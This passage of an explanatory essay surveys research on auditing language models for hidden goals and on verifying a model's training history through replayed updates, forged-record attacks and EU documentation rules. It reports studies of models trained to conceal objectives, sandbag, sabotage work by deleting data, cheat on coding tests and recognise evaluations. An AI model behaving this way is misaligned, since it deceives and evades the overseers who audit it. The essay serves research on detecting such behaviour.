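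The winning teams went beyond an internal audit by using evidence about the model's past to find something inside it. Records should help in this way if internal organisation determines whether a model malfunctions. But the study does not show how much of the teams' success came from the training data, because the losing team had access to neither the data nor the weights.

A later experiment separates the effects of the tools more clearly by using AI agents instead of people. Researchers can restart an agent as often as they like, while a human team cannot repeat the game once it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with tools for conversation, data analysis and interpretability found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. The agent often fixed on an early guess, but success rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents in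 parallel and pooled their findings. Success depended heavily on both searching the training data and using interpretability tools. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so it might do less well on an unfamiliar one.

The replication suggests why training data is so useful. After its final round of training, the copied model almost never revealed its goal in conversation, and a technique that had worked on 11.4% of attempts with the original model almost always failed. But the researchers found a feature (a recurring pattern of activation) inside the copied model that appeared both when it was exploiting a bias and when it read the invented documents about biases.

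Before this training, however, the feature was active mainly on text about chemistry and other technical subjects. Someone without the documents might have taken it for a chemistry feature. The replication did not include an auditing game, so it is unclear whether the feature would have led a team to the answer.

### How well auditors do now

A single model is a narrow test, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench from 56 models. Each is a version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per attempt.

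With ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without examining the model's internals. It used a second AI model to write many varied texts for the target model to continue. Tools that used the target model's activations did less well. One tool shifted these activations in a direction associated with honesty and reduced success to 22.3%, partly because models then reported faults they did not have, which misled the agent.

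Internal tools still helped in some cases. One version of the model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this through conversation in only 1 of 16 attempts. With a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, it succeeded in 14. In other cases, a tool found the right clue but the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A tool pointed to features about programming competitions, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help.

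The agent's success depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models from the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% on those from the hardest. An auditor can therefore use training records to judge how much weight to give a clean result. Suppose these figures are the share of bad models that an audit catches, and again that it wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If 20% of models are bad, a clean result lowers the probability that a model is bad to about 11% for the easiest kind and 17% for the hardest.

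AuditBench cannot supply the false-alarm rate in this calculation, because every one of its models has a hidden behavior. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also included harmless models. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they concealed their abilities in tests, and another team tried to identify those two. In the first round, the auditing team caught one of them and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. Its miss rate of 50% and false-alarm rate of 100% add up to 1.5, which is worse than the total of 1 expected from tossing a coin. When the rules allowed further training of the models, the team classified two of the five correctly.

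An easier test had a much better result. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. A human auditor working with an AI agent distinguished these three from two harmless models within two hours. The agent's reports and scores identified only one saboteur. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these were lost when it summarised thousands of test conversations. The human found the examples by reading the most suspicious conversations.

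Neither study gives a reliable estimate of error rates, because each had only five models. But the good and bad models had different weights, so a better audit could in principle reduce both error rates to zero. If one of two identical models malfunctions and the other does not, no improvement in tools can bring the sum of the two error rates below 1.

Auditors also have to consider whether a model can recognise a test and behave better than usual. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures how easy it is to tell an automated audit of a coding model from real use. Giving the auditing agent real instructions, tools and code raised the average realism score from 4.6% to 32.8%, although the models cheated about as often as before.

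Interpretability could help here, since a model's activations may show that it recognises a test. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda says that Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 knew it was being evaluated influenced his team's plans. The team has moved towards problems where it can measure whether interpretability helps make today's models safer. This aim is more modest than complete knowledge of a model's internals, which would settle every question of malfunction if internal organisation determines whether a model is malfunctioning.

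## Whether a model's training history can be verified

On the historical view, an auditor needs training records to decide whether a model malfunctions. Those records usually come from the developer, who may have a reason to falsify them. For example, someone selling a network with a damaged weight would benefit from a record showing that the weight had never changed. Much of the research on checking such records comes from privacy law, which raises a similar question about a model's past.

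### What it means to unlearn

Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, people can ask a company to delete their data. If the company has trained a model on the data, deleting the stored copy may not be enough, because models memorise some of what they train on. *Machine unlearning* aims to produce the model that would exist if certain data had never been used in training. The exact method is to discard the model and train a new one without the data, which takes a lot of computation. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights and count as successful if the result is close to what retraining would have produced.

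Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that this test of success is mistaken, because different datasets, even ones with no examples in common, can produce exactly the same weights. Each update depends on the average slope of the loss over a small batch of examples, and two different batches can have the same average.

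In the one-weight network, two different batches can produce the same update. At *w* = 0, the slope for an example is minus its input times its target. A batch with the examples (input 1, target 1) and (input 1, target 3) has slopes of −1 and −3, which average −2. A batch with two copies of (input 1, target 2) has the same average. With a learning rate of 1, either batch moves the weight to 2.

Suppose the developer used the first batch, and the person who supplied the target of 3 asks for its removal. Retraining on the second batch would give *w* = 2, the weight the network already has. If the test for unlearning is closeness to a retrained model, the network passes without any change, even though the developer trained it on that example. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure and not of the weights. A company can usefully show an auditor only that it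 ran a suitable procedure.

Suppose someone asks a developer to remove their data from a trained model. If another person supplied identical data, the developer might credit the training to that copy and leave the model unchanged. That seems harmless. But if the developer could pass off any piece of training data as any other, it would never have to retrain the model, whoever asked.

Intrinsic duplicates can therefore differ in whether they have unlearned someone's data, and this difference may matter legally. This gives the historical view of malfunction a precedent, though it does not show that malfunction also depends on history. Even in the privacy case, history may not be all that matters, because many people who ask for deletion mainly want the model not to reveal their data, and duplicates reveal the same things.

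Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, accept that no one can verify a model's training history from its weights, and ask companies for a cryptographic proof that they ran an agreed procedure. Proving the unlearning step alone would not be enough, because the company could have lied about the original training, or could delete the data in one round and put them back in the next. The proofs therefore cover the whole sequence of training and unlearning. They tested the method on regression models and simple neural networks.

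### Replaying a training record

A more common approach is to replay parts of the training. The developer keeps a record of the checkpoints, the batch used at each step and settings such as the learning rate. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the recorded update and compares the result with the next checkpoint:

error = ‖recorded wₜ₊₁ − g(wₜ, batchₜ)‖.

Here *g* is the update rule, and the bars stand for the distance between the two lists of weights. The verifier accepts the step if the error is below a chosen tolerance.

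Suppose a record lists an update that moved a weight from 0.4 to 0.72, with input 1, target 2 and a learning rate of 0.2. The replay gives 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.72, so the error is zero. If the record falsely listed the target as 1, the replay would give 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52. The error would be 0.2, and the verifier would reject the step.

The tolerance allows for rounding differences between honest replays, which can add the same numbers in different orders. One cause is auto-tuning, in which the software times several ways of doing a calculation and picks the fastest. Developers can turn it off, but different kinds of GPU may still add in different orders. The rounding differences do not build up over a long run because each replayed step starts from a recorded checkpoint.

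Thudi and colleagues point out that a successful replay shows only that a record is plausible. The two developers who reached *w* = 2 in one update are an extreme case. Both have the checkpoints 0 and 2, so the one who wanted halving could submit the other's training example, and the replay would pass even with a tolerance of zero. A second update would have exposed the lie, because the doubling example leaves the weight at 2 while the halving example moves it to −4.

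### Whether false records can pass

Large networks are much harder to match, because a false batch has to produce nearly the right change in every weight at once. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), Suliman, Halimi and colleagues measured how close existing false records come to a match. They first replayed honest records ten times and noted the largest error. For LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, the errors were roughly as follows.

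| | Same kind of GPU | Different kind of GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-tuning on | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Auto-tuning off | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

They also tested two other models and VGGmini, an image classifier with 5.7 million weights trained on the CIFAR10 collection of small photographs. Model size made little difference to the honest errors, but less precise number formats made them much larger. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, the largest error was about 7 × 10⁻⁵ for LeNet and 6 × 10⁻⁴ for VGGmini.

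False records produced much larger errors. When every example in a batch was false, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest error from an honest record, for every model, in the 32-bit format and the more precise of two 16-bit formats. In bfloat16, the less precise one, they were about 100 times as large. Records with only one false example per batch were harder to catch. Their errors ranged from about ten times the honest level to nearly 100,000 times, but in bfloat16 some were no larger than honest errors. However, training usually goes through the data several times, so a developer who wants to hide an example has to replace it every time it appears, and how well the replacement matched varied widely over a training run.

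Suliman and colleagues conclude that existing false records cannot fool a verifier who has chosen the tolerance carefully. Choosing it is difficult. Suppose a verifier sees honest errors of 10⁻⁸ on her own GPU and sets the tolerance there. An honest developer who trained LeNet on another kind of GPU could produce an error of 10⁻⁶ and fail. If she raises the tolerance to 10⁻⁶ so that he passes, she also accepts errors up to a hundred times as large from dishonest developers.

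*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), by Teodora Baluta and colleagues, sets a stricter standard, an exact match. The paper gives conditions that a verifier can check on a particular checkpoint. If they hold, no other batch could have produced exactly that checkpoint at that step. Every checkpoint the team sampled met the conditions, including some that earlier researchers had judged possible to reach with other data. Those researchers had allowed small errors, and Baluta's team found that such errors grow during training into clear differences between the final models. According to Suliman and colleagues, the paper also proves that existing methods of making false records cannot produce an exact match. In a talk, Baluta presented the work as a way for courts to settle disputes over whether companies trained on copyrighted material.

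Suliman and colleagues object that a tolerance of zero is unrealistic when the verifier lacks the original hardware. The objection is weaker if the developer chose in advance to train more slowly with a method that produces identical bits on different machines, such as the software behind OPEN-1B or the exact sums of Rhyner and colleagues. A verifier could then demand a perfect match.

### How rare suitable substitutes are

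The experiments show that known methods fail, but a better one might succeed. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, therefore ask how many suitable substitutes exist at all. Let *d* numbers describe an example, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Another example is a suitable substitute if the slopes it produces are within a distance ε of the original's. Their main theorem says that the suitable substitutes fill a volume of at most

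C × ε^((d − r)/2),

where *C* does not depend on ε. Roughly, *r* is the number of directions in which we can change an example with little effect on the slopes. If *d* = 10 and *r* = 2, the exponent is 4, so making the tolerance ten times smaller makes the bound 10,000 times smaller.

The theorem applies to a bounded region of possible weights and examples, and ε must be small. It also assumes that

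- the loss is smooth, in that its second derivatives with respect to the weights and the data exist and are continuous,
- the sensitivity of the slopes to the data does not itself change abruptly, and
- *r* is less than *d*, so there is always at least one direction in which changing the example changes the slopes at some minimum rate.

A second version bounds the probability that a randomly drawn example is a suitable substitute. It assumes that the probability of an example varies smoothly and that extreme examples are very rare. Dixit and colleagues also extend the results to batches and to losses that are smooth almost everywhere.

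The bound is less reassuring for large models. Dixit and colleagues find that *r* is 2 for linear regression, but say it may be hard to determine in general. The constant *C* contains the factor 24ᵈ, which is about 6 × 10¹³ when *d* is 10. At a fixed tolerance, the bound grows without limit as *d* increases, so it may not rule anything out for a photograph with thousands of pixels. Substitutes that are rare in random samples could still be easy to construct deliberately. Dixit and colleagues expect constructed substitutes to look unlike ordinary data, in which case statistical tests might reveal them.

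### Recording training as it happens

Repeating the entire training run would be a safe check for a model trained with exact arithmetic, but it takes as much computing power as the original training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud noted in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) that a government doing this would need as much computing power for audits as all AI developers combined. They found a test that requires less computation. It relies on the fact that a language model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, an advantage that then fades. If a training record lists certain passages between two checkpoints, the verifier can test whether the model's predictions of those passages improved over that interval.

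Choi and colleagues' full set of checks can take as little as 1.3% of the computation used for the original training. The developer must commit in advance to a random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. They report that the checks caught every published kind of false record, but do not claim they would catch every possible one. They also acknowledge that any check using little computation will almost certainly miss changes to a few examples.

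Spot checks are good at detecting large numbers of false updates. If a verifier replays each update with a probability of 1%, a single false update escapes 99% of the time, but the probability that 100 false updates all escape is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and for 500 it is about 0.7%. However, *SciCheck* (2026), which describes another checking system, notes that people have made false records that pass the original replay test and take fewer resources to produce than honest training.

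The most practical recent system records training as it happens instead of relying on what the developer hands over later. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, attach a program to the training run that, for every update, records short fingerprints of the data, the weights before and after the update, and the running statistics. The weight fingerprint after one update must match the one before the next, so a developer cannot insert an unrecorded update. The program also replays about 1% of updates, chosen at random.

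Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. It almost always detected added, removed or swapped data in the amounts that earlier studies had found sufficient to corrupt a model. Training a model with 2 billion weights on two GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long as usual. The system slows training least in this kind of setup, because it can copy the weights while the GPUs are exchanging data. With access to the training data, a verifier can also check whether the developer used or left out a particular example. This fits Thudi and colleagues' conclusion, because the system records evidence about the training procedure as it runs. The weak point is that Liu and Sharma assume the developer cannot alter or imitate the recording program, although it runs on the developer's own machines.

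Cryptographic proofs could reduce the need for that trust, but researchers are only beginning to define and build them for training, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Liu and Sharma cite one method that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights, and they say such methods are usually too slow to be practical. None of these systems can produce a trustworthy record of a model's training if the developer didn't keep one.

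### What a perfect record leaves out

A verifier who has confirmed every update in a training run knows that the run took place and which weights it produced. She can compare hashes to confirm that a file contains those weights, but a duplicate with a different origin would have the same hash. This hardly matters for a large model, since nobody will get the same weights by chance. But for a network with only one weight, a training record that ends in *w* = 2 fits every such network with that weight, including those whose weight came from a random number generator.

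Replaying the recorded updates also would not reveal whether the training scores came from medical records or from people whose opinions always happened to be right. On the historical view, this difference could affect the model's function.

A verifier may also need to know about discarded runs, because on Buller's strong version of the historical theory, whether copies of a merged network have a function can depend on whether its developer tried and deleted other networks. The verifier would need a full list of the deleted networks, or good evidence that there were none. It is much harder to prove that no other runs happened than to use a record to prove that one did.

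A training record also does not show what happened after training, such as a typing school copying a translation model for its practice texts. Nor does it show what the developers wanted, which matters if whether a model malfunctions depends on an outside standard. The two labs with the coin-playing model could truthfully submit identical records.

A verifier has to rely on ordinary evidence such as emails, contracts and testimony for all these facts. Courts often establish people's intentions and past conduct this way, though with less certainty than a matching hash provides.

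### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers to record some of the information that a replay leaves out. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. Under Article 53, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, providers must document how they trained and tested the model, keep that documentation up to date, and publish a summary of the training content. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

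According to Prighter's *Annex XI*, an annex to the Act requires the provider to describe the training methods, the type and origin of the data, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is "designed to optimise for". The last two items come closest to recording an intention. If the Act covered the coin-playing models, both labs might truthfully write that they had optimised for touching the coin. Only their reasons would differ, since the second lab could explain that it used the coin to mark the right-hand end.

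Providers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice fill in a standard form describing how a model was trained, but nobody could repeat the training from that description. A copy of the form published by Dastra recommends about 400 words on the training process and 200 on the reasons for design choices. *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm AKD, lists the training process, the data and the computing resources among the form's topics. Discarded runs are not a separate topic, though a developer might mention them when explaining a design choice. Signatories must keep old versions of the form until ten years after the model goes on the market, so an investigator could at least check whether a developer's account had changed.

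Few people can see the full account of a model's training. According to the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, regulators receive the information meant for them only if the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, requests it. Developers must give some information to companies that build products on their model, even if those companies don't ask for it. This information, listed in the European Commission's *Annex 12*, includes the type and origin of the training data but not the reasons for the developer's design choices.
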